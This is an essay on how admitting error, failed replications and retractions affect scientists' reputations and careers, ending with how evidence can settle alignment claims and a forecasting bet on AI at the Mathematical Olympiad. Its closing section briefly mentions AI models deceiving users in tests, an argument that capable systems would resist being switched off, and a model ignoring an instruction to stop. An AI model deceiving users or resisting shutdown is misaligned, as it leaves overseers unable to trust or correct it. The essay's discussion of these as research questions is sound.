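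Ratings of the author who published a failed self-replication and the one who dismissed it differed greatly in both countries, but participants knew about the dismissed study only because the story described it. In real life it would go unpublished. Colleagues would see only the original paper and would presumably judge its author much as participants judged X at the start. An author deciding whether to publish a failure should therefore compare the rating for publishing it with that first rating. On this comparison, the reputational gain was modest in the United States and close to zero in Austria.

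A scientist who admits error also weakens the original finding. Participants in both countries thought the result less likely to be true after X published the failed self-replication, and in Austria its rated correctness fell by 0.42. Their confidence should fall, but a reputation for honesty then has to make up for the lost result, which for some scientists is the one that made them known.

The format of the survey may have inflated the ratings. Each participant saw all the developments in turn, so the contrast between good and bad conduct was hard to miss. Reading the stories also made people value replication more. Brohmer and colleagues asked some participants before the stories, and others afterwards, how important replication studies are. Those asked afterwards gave an average of 6.16 on a seven-point scale, against 5.60 for those asked before. Some of the admiration for researchers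 who respond well to replication may therefore have come from the survey.

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two online studies in which a total of 702 German speakers, mostly laypeople, read interviews with fictional psychologists. The interviews did not mention a failed replication. In the first study, a Dr. Romberg brought up his own earlier research unprompted. Some readers saw a version in which he said he now doubted his results because, given what he currently knew about methods, the study had weaknesses, while others saw one in which he said he had no doubts and the study had no weaknesses. Readers rated the doubting Romberg higher on a combined score for integrity and benevolence. His doubts had no significant effect on his rated expertise or on how credible readers expected his future research to be.

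The first study compared the doubter with a scientist who claimed that an old study had no weaknesses, which few scientists would do, so the comparison favored the doubter. For the second study, Altenmüller and colleagues added a version in which the scientist, now called Dr. Kugler, described his findings without commenting on their reliability. On a six-point scale, readers rated his expertise at 5.14 when he voiced doubts, 5.10 when he made no comment and 4.56 when he insisted that the findings were definite. For integrity and benevolence, the scores were 5.00, 4.79 and 4.23. Insisting lowered Kugler's ratings, but voicing doubt and making no comment did not differ significantly on any measure.

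This is the most direct comparison available between volunteering a doubt and keeping it private, and it gives scientists little reason to expect much harm or benefit from volunteering one. Altenmüller and colleagues analyzed ratings from 288 people and could have missed a small effect in either direction, but a large penalty for doubt is unlikely. However, Kugler's doubts were very mild. He said there might be reasons the results did not apply today and that he viewed them as preliminary, which a careful scientist could say of almost any study. Carney's statement that she did not believe in her own effect was far stronger.

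Readers in the first study responded more to Romberg's plans than to his doubts. He also told the interviewer whether he would adopt reforms such as registering his hypotheses in advance and sharing his data. Readers rated his integrity and benevolence at 3.83 when he doubted his old study but rejected the reforms, and at 4.65 when he had no doubts but planned to adopt some of the reforms. Altenmüller and colleagues think the reforms may have overshadowed his earlier remarks because he discussed them at the end of the interview, just before readers rated him. Even so, an author who disowns a paper may gain more by explaining what they now do differently.

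Many people also misread the interview. Of the 521 people who completed the first study, 105 could not correctly answer questions about whether Romberg had criticized his own study and whether he planned reforms. Altenmüller and colleagues excluded them, so the published ratings come only from people who had understood him.

### When giving way looks bad

Some earlier experiments had less encouraging results. In the 1970s Robert Cialdini and his colleagues had people watch a brief argument in which one person gave way and admitted being wrong. The onlookers thought less of that person, although the winner of the argument thought better of them. Fetterman and Sassenberg, who summarize these experiments, point out that the person yielded easily.

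Onlookers and the winners of an argument judge a change of mind differently, which matters in any field with rival camps. The camp a researcher joins may admire the change, while others may see someone who is easily swayed. A psychologist who concedes after a large replication has failed twice can hardly look easily swayed, but an alignment researcher who drops an argument after a forum exchange is much closer to the situation that Cialdini's onlookers saw. Ebersole and colleagues list the effect of opposing camps among the questions they left open.

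The kind of error may matter too. Altenmüller and colleagues describe an experiment by Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2016) in which a science blogger admitted overgeneralizing some results in a post. Readers rated the blogger higher for integrity and benevolence but lower for expertise. Romberg's admission did not lower his rated expertise, and Altenmüller and colleagues think his wording may explain the difference. He attributed his doubts to what he had since learned about methods, so he came across as a scientist who had improved. The blogger may have seemed careless and likely to repeat the mistake.

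Trust may also depend on who conveys a scientist's humility. In five preregistered studies with 2,034 participants, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues examined intellectual humility, which roughly means recognizing that one's beliefs may be wrong. Participants who read that a scientist was high in this quality trusted the scientist more than those who read that the scientist was low in it. But when scientists communicated their humility directly, trust often failed to rise and sometimes fell, according to Neuroscience News' *Public Trust in Scientists Grows with Intellectual Humility*. Admitting a particular error differs from expressing general humility because it gives readers something concrete to check. But a public disavowal also comes directly from the scientist, so an audience may still wonder what the scientist hopes to gain from it.

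### Whether women pay more

Some academics have the impression that women are attacked more often than men when their findings fail to replicate. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) reports studies of whether women fare worse in this situation. Participants read an invented news article about a well-known experiment in which people felt happier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forced them to smile. The article attributed the experiment to either Dr. Brian Strack or Dr. Karen Strack and reported that a large replication had either succeeded or failed.

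A failed replication badly damaged the researcher's reputation. In a sample of 266 American adults, those who read that a replication had failed rated the researcher 0.98 standard deviations lower for competence and 0.91 lower for integrity than those who read that it had succeeded. In a sample of 252 students, the differences were 0.66 for competence and 0.91 for integrity. After reading of a failure, the adults were also less inclined to attend a public lecture by the researcher, and the students were less inclined to take a class. Karen Strack fared no worse than Brian in either sample. Samples of this size could miss a small difference between the sexes, but they should have been enough to detect a large one.

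The researchers also looked at a blog that ranked 400 social and personality psychologists by how trustworthy their published results appeared. About a third of those listed were women, and they did not rank lower than the men. The blog did not explain how its author chose the names, so it is hard to know what share of women to expect.

These results qualify Fetterman and Sassenberg's reassuring message. Scientists may overestimate the harm a failed replication does to them and still be right that it is serious. However, comparing a failed replication with a successful one makes the harm look larger, because success improves ratings. In the Austrian survey, a success raised rated competence by 0.55 points on an 11-point scale and a failure lowered it by 0.94, so more than a third of the gap came from the gain after a success.

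The experiments did not test whether women gain as much as men by admitting error, because everyone who read about a failure read about the same kind of reaction. The news article included quotes meant to make the researcher seem overconfident, which the psychologists running the study expected to provoke more hostility toward a woman than toward a man. An earlier version without such quotes had produced nearly identical results.

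### Admissions that the stories leave out

None of the fictional scientists confessed to p-hacking. The scientist in Fetterman and Sassenberg's experiment had been wrong about an effect, and Romberg had learned more about methods since his study. But seven of the 13 loss-of-confidence statements were admissions of p-hacking. This difference could change the ratings a good deal, because an admission in Fetterman and Sassenberg's experiment helped mostly by making participants less inclined to suspect questionable research practices. A scientist who admits to such practices confirms the suspicion, and would have to rely on being admired for honesty. The experiments are therefore better evidence about conceding that a result was wrong than about the kind of disclosure Rohrer and colleagues were trying to encourage.

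The scientists in the stories also admitted error only once, so the experiments did not test how people judge repeated admissions. People may see a first admission as integrity but a fourth as a sign of poor work. The raters also knew almost nothing else about the scientists. Fetterman and Sassenberg wanted later studies to vary the scientist's seniority and record, and asked whether a junior researcher might be unable to find a job after a failed replication. A professor with 80 other papers would probably be judged differently from a doctoral student with two.

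The participants had nothing at stake in the admission, and their ratings had no consequences for them. They had not spent two years building on the finding, were not co-authors who shared the blame and did not have to choose between this scientist and another for a post. The experiments also leave out co-authors' feelings, a common worry in the loss-of-confidence survey. Fetterman and Sassenberg expect real cases to show larger effects than their story did. The effects could equally be smaller, since people who know a colleague's work can judge by much more than one online comment.

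Ebersole and colleagues give one real example. LeBel and Campbell reported that they had twice failed to replicate a finding by the psychologist Matthew Vess. The journal's editor invited Vess to reply. He declined, told the editor he was dismayed by the failures, and called his critics' interpretation of them fair and reasonable. Ebersole and colleagues find it hard to imagine that this response damaged his reputation, but they did not measure the effect.

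In most of the stories, the evidence was also unusually clear. Participants judging the replies in Fetterman and Sassenberg's experiment knew that a large study had failed twice, so they could see that the author who conceded was probably right to do so. Alignment researchers who abandon a forecast or an argument often have no such result to point to. They are more like Dr. Kugler, who had doubts but no new data, and whose ratings were about the same whether or not he admitted his doubts.

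Other scientists' opinions matter most to a scientist's career, but scientists made up a small part of the people in these experiments. Ebersole and colleagues surveyed 313 psychology researchers, who were not a representative sample of the profession, and found that they mostly agreed with the public. Both groups gave their best ratings to a researcher who accepted a failed replication, investigated it or published one of their own. The psychology researchers were more forgiving than the public toward someone who published a result and moved on. Ebersole and colleagues attributed this to the researchers' knowledge of the pressure to produce new findings.

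The same researchers were less hopeful about who gets rewarded. Ebersole and colleagues asked them to compare a scientist who produces "boring but certain" results with one who produces "exciting but uncertain" results. By wide margins, they considered the boring scientist better and more ethical, but expected the exciting one to get a job, keep it and become more celebrated. The general public, by contrast, thought the boring scientist would do better in the job market. Slightly more researchers said they would rather be the boring scientist than the exciting one, and more than twice as many said they should be.

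## Voluntary retractions and what follows for their authors

The rating experiments measured only how strangers scored fictional scientists who admitted error. When a real scientist withdraws a paper, a dated public notice remains, and researchers have used thousands of these notices to trace authors' later citations and careers. The outcomes they found look much worse than the ratings. But many of the notices followed fraud or plagiarism, and often the authors had not requested them, so the averages need to be broken down by the reason for the retraction and by who requested it before they can guide someone who has found an honest mistake.

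### Correction, replacement and retraction

An author who finds an error in a published paper can ask the journal to correct, replace or retract it. A correction, or corrigendum, fixes part of the paper and leaves the rest in place. A replacement article reports the study again without the error, and the journal links the old version to it. A retraction withdraws the whole paper, though the text often remains available with a notice that it is no longer part of the scientific record.

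The journal's editors, the authors' employer, and all or some of the authors can also start a retraction, according to *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015), so one co-author may seek a retraction that another opposes. In the United States, the federal Office of Research Integrity investigates suspected misconduct in research funded by the National Institutes of Health, and its reports often come before retractions. Outside critics have to persuade the journal to act. According to Rohrer and colleagues, many medical journals publish letters of correction late or not at all, and some authors have met delay and reluctance when they tried to correct or retract their own work.

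Authors have no standard protocol for choosing a remedy. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that a simple computing error with serious consequences may call for a full retraction, while a complicated confound may call for a longer commentary. A corrigendum may be enough for a paper with a minor role in its field, but an error in a highly cited paper needs a more visible correction.

Authors who have made honest errors may avoid retraction because they don't want to be associated with fraud. Rohrer and colleagues note that retractions most often follow misconduct, and that the public therefore associates them with deliberate fraud. The association is only partly fair. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023), annotators read the notices of 1,250 retracted papers and attributed 28% of the retractions to mistakes, 25% to plagiarism and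 20% to other misconduct. The remaining notices gave another reason, an unclear one or none. Between 30% and 50% of the plagiarism cases involved authors who had reused their own text. Mistakes were the largest single group, but plagiarism and other misconduct together were more common, so a reader who knows only that a paper was retracted still has good reason to suspect wrongdoing.

A retraction notice may not make clear whether the cause was a mistake or misconduct. Notices range from detailed explanations to a single sentence. Azoulay and colleagues believe that journals often blur this distinction to avoid lawsuits or the work of establishing the facts. The stigma of retraction probably also reinforces itself. If honest authors choose quieter remedies, fraud makes up a larger share of retractions, which gives other honest authors more reason to avoid retracting their own papers.

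Rebecca Willén, one of the psychologists who submitted a loss-of-confidence statement, opposes retraction for questionable research practices. She argues that the threat of retraction would discourage authors from disclosing what they did. These practices are also so common that readers might wrongly assume that a paper that hasn't been retracted is free of them. She would rather have authors add information to old papers than have journals remove them.

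### A faulty timer and a faulty model

Two of the 13 loss-of-confidence statements describe authors who contacted the journal. One of them, Julia Strand, studied listening effort, the mental work of understanding speech against background noise. Participants heard words, sometimes while watching a circle that changed with the loudness of the speech, and Strand measured their effort by how fast they responded. They appeared to respond faster with the circle. While trying to replicate and extend the study, she discovered that her program had added a delay to the timer in the condition without the circle.

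The delay had affected every response in that condition in the same way, so Strand could correct for it and reanalyze the data. She and her co-authors contacted the journal, *Psychonomic Bulletin & Review*, which invited them to submit a replacement. The original article remains available, unretracted, with a link to the new one. The reanalysis reversed the finding. The circle "reduces listening effort" in the title of the 2018 article and "increases" it in the title of the 2020 replacement.

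Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine could not save their result with a reanalysis. With their co-authors, they had reported that women's preference for attractive makeup rises with their testosterone, and had shared the data and analysis code. A colleague who planned to use both in a workshop on statistical models noticed that the published model lacked random slopes. The study observed each woman repeatedly, and random slopes allow for the possibility that women differ in how strongly they react to attractive makeup or to a change in testosterone. Without random slopes, the reactions of a few people can look like a general pattern, which raises the rate of false positives.

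Jones and DeBruine looked into the problem for a couple of days and agreed with their colleague. The effect they had based their interpretation on was no longer significant in a model with random slopes. They immediately asked *Psychological Science* to retract the article.

In some respects these were easy cases. Each error was in a specific part of a program or a model, and once someone had pointed it out, nobody had to weigh conflicting evidence. Neither statement describes hidden analyses or selective reporting. Both papers were also recent and had only nine citations each in Rohrer and colleagues' 2019 count, so few people had built on them. Most of the doubts in the loss-of-confidence survey were less specific than these errors.

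Strand found her own error, while Jones and DeBruine heard about theirs from someone else and then asked for the retraction themselves. Both retractions were voluntary, but only Strand could have kept the error secret. This difference affects the statistics on careers.

### A retraction after outside criticism

Leading reformers of psychology have also had a paper retracted. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick et al., 2023) tested whether findings replicate well when researchers use the best available methods from the start. Its 17 authors included Brian Nosek, who led much of the work on replication in psychology; Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*; and Charles Ebersole and Jordan Axt, who had worked with Nosek on a survey of opinions about the fictional Researcher X.

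According to a news release from UC Santa Barbara, laboratories at four universities discovered and replicated 16 new findings over six years. The release credits preregistration (publicly registering a study's plan in advance), large samples, and replications that closely followed the original methods. One of the researchers called the result "an existence proof" that a high rate of replication was possible.

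Bak-Coleman and Devezer then submitted a formal critique to *Nature Human Behaviour*. It led to an investigation of more than seven months, after which the journal retracted the paper, as Jessica (2024) recounts in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, on a statistics blog. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the grounds from the retraction notice. The authors had misstated the hypotheses that the project as a whole was designed to test. They said they had preregistered the measures and analyses that supported the claim in their title, but they had not. They had also selected outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data, and reported data and analyses incompletely.

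None of these grounds involves invented data. Choosing outcomes after seeing the results is the kind of freedom Nelson and his colleagues warned about in 2011. Carney admitted to similar practices in 2016, and neither she nor her journal's editor thought they required a retraction. *Nature Human Behaviour* may have taken a harsher view because of the untrue statement about preregistration, which had given readers one reason to trust the result. Standards may also have tightened in the eight years between the two decisions.

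Most research on how retractions affect careers sorts them into honest mistakes and misconduct, and this case doesn't fit well into either category. It is also a reason not to treat a public commitment to good methods as protection against error. The authors knew more than almost anyone about how flexible analysis misleads people, yet outsiders had to raise the problem.

### Citations to an author's earlier work

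Scientists who lose trust in a colleague after a retraction may cite that colleague's other papers less. Azoulay and colleagues tested this in biomedicine. They started with 1,129 papers published between 1977 and 2007 that journals had retracted before 2009. They excluded 202 whose claims remained valid, mostly cases of plagiarism or duplicate publication. From the rest, they identified 376 authors on the faculty of American medical schools and compared them with 759 faculty members who had published neighboring articles in the same journal issues.

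They then followed yearly citations to articles these people had published before the retraction, excluding self-citations and any article on the same narrow topic as the retracted one. A retraction cannot change the quality of an unrelated paper already in print, so a fall in its citations relative to the comparison group's probably reflects a lower opinion of the author.

Citations to this earlier work fell by 10.7% on average, and the loss grew over the years. The fall was 8.2% after honest mistakes and 17.6% after misconduct. Most of the honest mistakes were problems such as contaminated samples; in one case, the authors had analyzed the genes of a butterfly they thought was a dragonfly. Azoulay and colleagues report the difference between the two groups as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic of 1.64 reaches that level only in a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives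 a p-value of about .10.

The next table shows their estimates for eminent and less eminent scientists, converted into percentages. Eminent scientists are those in the top quarter of the sample by either citations or research funding.

| Author's standing before the retraction | Fall in citations after an honest mistake | Fall in citations after misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter by citations | 7.6% | 17.4% |
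| Lower three quarters by citations | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Top quarter by funding | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Lower three quarters by funding | 12.6% | 14.1% |

Eminent scientists suffered more than others after misconduct. After honest mistakes they did no worse, and may have done better as measured by funding. The exact values deserve little weight because several of the estimates for mistakes are not individually statistically significant. The overall fall after misconduct is also larger than the fall in either of the two citation groups, which shows that the estimates are sensitive to how the sample is divided.

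Azoulay and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how readers learn about a scientist. Suppose readers give a scientist a probability *p* of being reliable, and that unreliable scientists have retractions α times as often as reliable ones. The number α is a likelihood ratio. After a retraction, the probability falls from *p* to

*p* / (*p* + α(1 − *p*)).

With α = 2, a scientist whom readers thought 80% likely to be reliable falls to 67%, and one at 50% falls to 33%, so the better-regarded scientist loses slightly less. With α = 25, the first falls to 14% and the second to 4%, so the better-regarded scientist loses more. These values of α are illustrations, not estimates. If readers treat a mistake as weak evidence of unreliability and misconduct as strong evidence, misconduct should hurt eminent scientists the most, as it did.

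An event that happens equally often to reliable and unreliable people has an α of 1 and should not harm a person's reputation. This could apply to an alignment researcher who revises a forecast when new evidence arrives, if readers think good forecasters do this at least as often as bad ones.

The model also predicts that if misconduct is a stronger sign of unreliability, it should make up a smaller share of eminent scientists' retractions than of others'. Azoulay and colleagues found nearly equal shares, 38% for eminent scientists and 42% for others. Readers may therefore be wrong about how much misconduct reveals, or may hear more about famous offenders. They may also be punishing misconduct to deter it, in which case the lost citations are not purely a judgment of the earlier work.

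The honest mistakes in this study include both those that authors reported and those that someone else exposed. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) separated the two in *The Retraction Penalty*, summarized in Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?*. They compared each author's other papers with papers by other people that had been cited at a similar rate until the retraction. In about 22% of retractions, the authors had reported the problem themselves, and their other work showed no detectable loss of citations. When someone else had reported it, the authors' other work was cited about 10% less after a few years.

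This is the most encouraging result in the career literature for a scientist with an error to report. It does not prove that the loss is zero, because a fifth of the retractions is a limited sample and the study could have missed a small effect. Azoulay and colleagues also criticize the team for assembling each author's publications by following chains of self-citation from the retracted paper, which could miss separate lines of work. The 8.2% loss that Azoulay and colleagues found after honest mistakes is compatible with this result if most of that loss fell on authors whose mistakes other people had found, but they did not separate mistakes by who found them.

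The result also doesn't show how much reporting would help a particular author. Few people who fabricate data turn themselves in, so self-reported problems are probably more innocent on average than those exposed by others. Some of the apparent benefit of reporting may therefore come from the errors being more innocent.

In 2019, Jin and colleagues compared people who had co-authored the same retracted paper. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the senior authors, who are listed last, escaped mostly unharmed. Their junior co-authors, typically graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, often suffered badly, and for some the retraction ended a career. This is compatible with the finding that eminent scientists lose most after misconduct, because Azoulay and colleagues excluded trainees and compared established scientists on different papers, while Jin and colleagues compared people of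 different rank on the same paper.

Jin and colleagues, however, excluded self-reported errors. They found that junior authors suffer much of the harm when others expose a problem, but did not examine what happens to juniors when the team reports it. A doctoral student who wants to report a shared mistake therefore can't use their findings to judge the risk.

### Who stops publishing

Losing citations is a mild penalty compared with leaving research. Memon and colleagues studied who left research in a much larger and more varied sample. Two of the three had a personal reason to study this, because a paper of their own had been retracted. They linked the Retraction Watch database to publication records and kept papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. After they removed mass retractions and authors with more than one retraction, they had 4,578 papers and 14,579 authors, most of them in biology,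 medicine, chemistry and physics.

Memon and colleagues counted an author as having left if the author stopped publishing or had a gap in publications that was unusually long for scientists who had started at about the same time. Of the authors who had left by 2020, 45.9% left around the retraction, meaning that they last published in the same year or the year before. The figure is easy to misread as a share of all authors with a retraction, and Memon and colleagues drop the qualification in their discussion. About 2,400 people left around the retraction, roughly one in six of the 14,579.

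| Average at the time of retraction | Left around the retraction | Stayed or left later |
|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | 2,400 | 10,342 |
| Years since first publication | 2.5 | 13.4 |
| Papers published | 5 | 69 |
| Collaborators | 14 | 198 |

The table omits another 1,837 authors who had stopped publishing at least two years before the retraction. Those who stopped publishing around the time of the retraction were mostly beginners, and 30% of them were women, compared with 25.5% of the others.

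Many beginners leave research whether or not they have a retraction. If a student publishes one paper, graduates and takes a job in industry, a retraction a year later will look as if it ended their scientific career. Memon and colleagues therefore matched 2,743 authors who had a retraction with scientists who had none. The two scientists in each pair were of the same gender, had started out in similar circumstances, and had published in the same discipline and at similarly ranked institutions in the year the later-retracted paper appeared. The authors with a retraction still stopped publishing earlier than their matches.

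A second analysis estimated how the yearly risk of leaving changed after a retraction, allowing for gender, discipline, experience and other differences. The published coefficient of about 1.75 corresponds to a risk nearly six times as high. This is probably an overestimate, because everyone in the analysis had a retraction at some point, and to have one they had to be still publishing when the retracted paper came out. Hardly any of them could have left before then, so the risk before the retraction looks artificially low. The matched comparison avoids this problem and is better evidence that retraction hastens departure, though it may not account for some differences between the two groups, such as the quality of their supervision.

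The reason for a retraction made a moderate difference to whether authors stopped publishing. Memon and colleagues' figures imply that about 15% of authors left publishing around the time of a retraction for a mistake, compared with about 19% for misconduct and 21% for plagiarism. These percentages exclude authors who had stopped publishing well before the retraction, and they are not adjusted for seniority or field. Even so, they suggest that having made an honest mistake protects authors less than one might hope. Junior authors who had nothing to do with the cause may leave after any kind of retraction.

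In the matched pairs, the more online attention a retraction drew, the wider the gap in departures between its authors and their matches. About three quarters of the papers drew no online attention in the six months before and after retraction. Without matching, the pattern reverses, with widely noticed retractions accounting for 4% of the authors who stayed and 2% of those who left. The matched comparison is more informative because well-known papers probably have more senior authors, who rarely leave. It is still hard to tell whether publicity drives people out or the worst offenses get the most publicity.

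Memon and colleagues compared 2,348 authors who kept publishing after a retraction with similar scientists over the following five years. Those with a retraction kept more of their old collaborators and found more new ones. The collaborators they kept were less senior and had published less, but the new ones were more highly cited. For authors whose papers had contained mistakes, there was no credible evidence that their collaborators differed in quality from those of the comparison group. Memon and colleagues speculate that retracting one's own paper may signal integrity and so attract collaborators. But networks were larger after both journal-led and author-led retractions, so a reputation for honesty cannot be the whole explanation.

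In the notices that the annotators read, journals led 40% of the retractions and authors led 48%, more than twice the 22% share of self-reported problems in the study by Lu and colleagues. The samples differ, and authors may also lead a retraction after someone else has found the error, as Jones and DeBruine did. Memon and colleagues broke down departures by seniority, institution, author position and reason for retraction, but not by who led the retraction, so their data cannot show whether authors who ask for a retraction stay in research longer than those who have one forced on them.

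### How good ratings and damaged careers can coexist

Most of the rating experiments compared scientists who admitted error after a finding failed with scientists who denied it. The career studies compared scientists who had a retraction with scientists who did not. It can be true both that authors do better by admitting a mistake than by denying it and that they still do worse than colleagues who never made one.

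The errors differ too, since the fictional scientists had been wrong in good faith. In the full sample of Memon and colleagues, only 24% of the papers had been retracted for mistakes, while 24% had been retracted for misconduct and 33% for plagiarism. The career averages therefore mostly describe people accused of something worse than anything in the stories. When Lu and colleagues looked only at authors who had reported the problem themselves, they no longer detected a loss of citations, which is much closer to what one would expect from the experiments.

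Seniority probably explains more of the gap than readers' opinions do. A student who retracts one of their two papers loses half of the published work an employer could judge them by, even if every colleague admires the decision. The retraction could end the student's career without anyone thinking badly of them, and a questionnaire about honesty and competence would not measure that harm.

Authors also choose whether to report their errors, and those who expect their careers to survive are more likely to do so. A tenured scientist with an innocent error, a cooperative journal and supportive co-authors has much less to fear than a postdoctoral researcher whose supervisor opposes a retraction. If most self-reporters resemble the tenured scientist, their good outcomes partly reflect their circumstances. A researcher in the postdoc's position may not fare as well.

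The career studies do not compare researchers who disclose an error with those who find one, say nothing and are never caught, because the silent group is hard to observe. That comparison would be the most useful one for a researcher deciding whether to disclose, since those who are never caught keep their papers and citations. The evidence favors reporting an error first if others are likely to discover it, because exposure by someone else harms a career more. It does not show that disclosure helps an author's career when nobody else is likely to find the error. The reason to disclose in that case is the author's obligation to other researchers.

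### Whether readers notice the correction

That case is weaker if readers keep relying on the result anyway. They mostly do after failed replications, at least in the studies by Hardwicke and colleagues and by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy that APS Observer describes. Hardwicke and colleagues object that authors cite the original without mentioning the replication or discussing why the two disagree. They do not claim that one contradictory replication must destroy confidence in the original. Some scientists still dispute the replications, and an author may have good reasons to side with the first result.

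One likely reason is that journals usually don't mark a paper when a replication of it fails. The failed replication appears as a separate article, often years later and in another journal, so someone who copies a reference from an older paper will not come across it. A retraction is more visible because the journal attaches it to the article. Even so, when matti, in *RETRACTED ARTICLE*, looked up the retracted paper by Protzko and colleagues, the journal had already changed the title to announce the retraction, but the link to the notice explaining it led to an error page.

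There is some evidence that scientists respond to retractions, and even that they respond too broadly. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, followed papers on the same topics as more than 1,100 retracted biomedical articles. These papers had a lasting 5% to 10% drop in citations, which was larger when the retracted article involved misconduct. Some of them may have depended on the false result and deserved to lose readers, but others probably lost citations because scientists had become wary of the whole topic. An author who retracts a paper may therefore harm colleagues who made no mistake, which could be one more reason for a small field to discourage retractions.

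Because these figures come from biomedicine and the replication studies mostly from psychology, the figures do not prove that a retraction changes more minds than a failed replication. But they fit the experience of psychologists who disowned their own work. Anyone who looks up Strand's 2018 article will find a link to the corrected result, whereas readers of Carney's power-pose paper had to come across her website to learn that she had disowned it.

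## How far evidence can settle alignment claims

Strand could correct her study of listening effort because she had found a faulty timer, and anyone who fixed the timing and reran the analysis would get the same reversed result. Alignment researchers can check some of their claims almost as conclusively. Other claims are harder to check because they concern AI systems that nobody has built, or research plans whose alternatives nobody tried. So the kind of claim affects what an alignment researcher could be wrong about and who could point it out.

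### Five kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | What would count as an error | Who could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result on a model | A model deceived its users in some share of test runs | A bug, a bad scoring rule, or a result that does not recur | Anyone with access to the model and the test |
| Claim that a method works | Debate between AI systems helps people judge disputed claims | The benefit vanishes against a fair comparison, or with other models or judges | Any team that can run the comparison |
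| Forecast | An AI system will win a mathematics gold medal by 2025 | Over many forecasts, events happen much more or less often than predicted | Anyone, once the dates have passed |
| Conceptual argument about future systems | A capable system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off | A step that does not follow, or a false premise | A critic can expose a bad step; a premise may have to wait for the systems themselves |
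| Research strategy | One line of work deserves years of effort | Another use of the same years would have achieved more | Nobody directly, because the other years never happened |

Researchers can often rerun a test on a model thousands of times for far less than psychologists spend recruiting participants, unless the company has withdrawn the model or kept the test private. But as in psychology, a result that replicates can still be misinterpreted. If a model ignores an instruction to stop, it may be pursuing a goal of its own, or the prompt may have been ambiguous, and researchers cannot tell which by repeating the same prompt.

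To show that a method works, researchers also need something to compare it with. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Supporters hope that people could use debate to supervise systems that know more than they do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) reports a test on disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with human judges who began with either mainstream or skeptical beliefs. The comparison was "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for the right answer only half the time. Without this comparison, any improvement might have come simply from having an AI adviser. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy, how their beliefs changed and how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and concluded that debate helps.

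Consultancy came from earlier research on debate, so the 2025 study also tested an existing idea in a new way, with judges who already held opinions. Psychologists would call this a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea by a different procedure, whereas a direct replication follows the original as closely as possible. Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, found that a direct replication affected psychologists' belief in a theory more than a conceptual one did. That is reasonable, because when a conceptual replication fails, researchers can always blame the new procedure. Alignment researchers often have to settle for conceptual replications, because the models they care about have usually changed since the original paper.

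The main hope of debate's supporters is that it will work with systems far more capable than the judges. Experiments on current systems can raise or lower confidence in that, but even many successful tests wouldn't settle it.

A single outcome rarely proves a forecaster wrong. If someone gives an event an 8% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been sound, since about one in twelve events given that chance should happen. It takes a long record to show that a forecaster's probabilities are poor, and most people who forecast the arrival of powerful AI have only a few forecasts that anyone can score so far.

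It can be hard to say what the error was in a conceptual argument or a research strategy. A critic may find a gap in the argument that a capable system would resist being switched off. But if the logic holds, people can still dispute the premises, such as whether future systems will pursue long-term goals at all. Someone who abandons a research strategy after five years may have no error to admit, because the strategy may have been worth trying.

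### What a failed replication is worth

The likelihood ratio in Azoulay and colleagues' model of retractions can be used with any evidence. It is the probability of an observation if one claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival claim is true. To revise a belief, a person converts its probability to odds, multiplies or divides the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

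Suppose a psychologist is 80% confident in a finding, which is odds of 4 to 1. Another laboratory repeats the study with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and finds nothing. This outcome has a probability of 95% if the finding is false and 10% if it is true, so the likelihood ratio against the finding is

0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5.

The odds fall from 4 to 4 / 9.5 = 0.42, a probability of about 30%, so after one failure the psychologist has good reason to doubt the finding. A second, independent failure of the same quality would lower the probability to 4%, leaving little reason to believe the finding.

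This calculation assumes that the effect, if real, is as large as the replicators planned for. In the 100 replications of 2015, the average effect was about half the original. If a real effect is half the planned size, the replication's power drops from 90% to about 37%, so the study would fail to detect it 63% of the time. The ratio shrinks to 0.95 / 0.63 = 1.5, and the psychologist's confidence falls only to 73%.

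Real replications have often been weak evidence. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* (Etz and Vandekerckhove, 2016) reanalyzed 72 of the original studies from the 2015 project and their replications. It used Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios averaged over a range of possible effect sizes, and allowed for publication bias. In 64% of cases, neither the original nor the replication gave strong evidence (a ratio of at least 10) for or against an effect. No replication gave strong evidence that an effect was absent. The two calculations differ, but a ratio of 9.5 is probably near the most that a single failed replication in that project could provide.

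### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how smoothly AI will progress toward very powerful systems. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction they disagreed on that would resolve soon. They chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students attempt six hard problems.

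Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI system built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win gold. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more, but Christiano later recorded Yudkowsky's forecast as simply 16%.

In July 2025, systems from both OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky had given this a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favor is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2. Someone who had been 80% confident in Christiano's view of AI progress over Yudkowsky's should have dropped to 67%. If no AI system had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favor would have been only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1.

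| Observation | Likelihood ratio against the belief | 80% confidence becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent failed replications | 90 | 4% |
| One failed replication | 9.5 | 30% |
| AI wins gold (against Christiano's view) | 2 | 67% |
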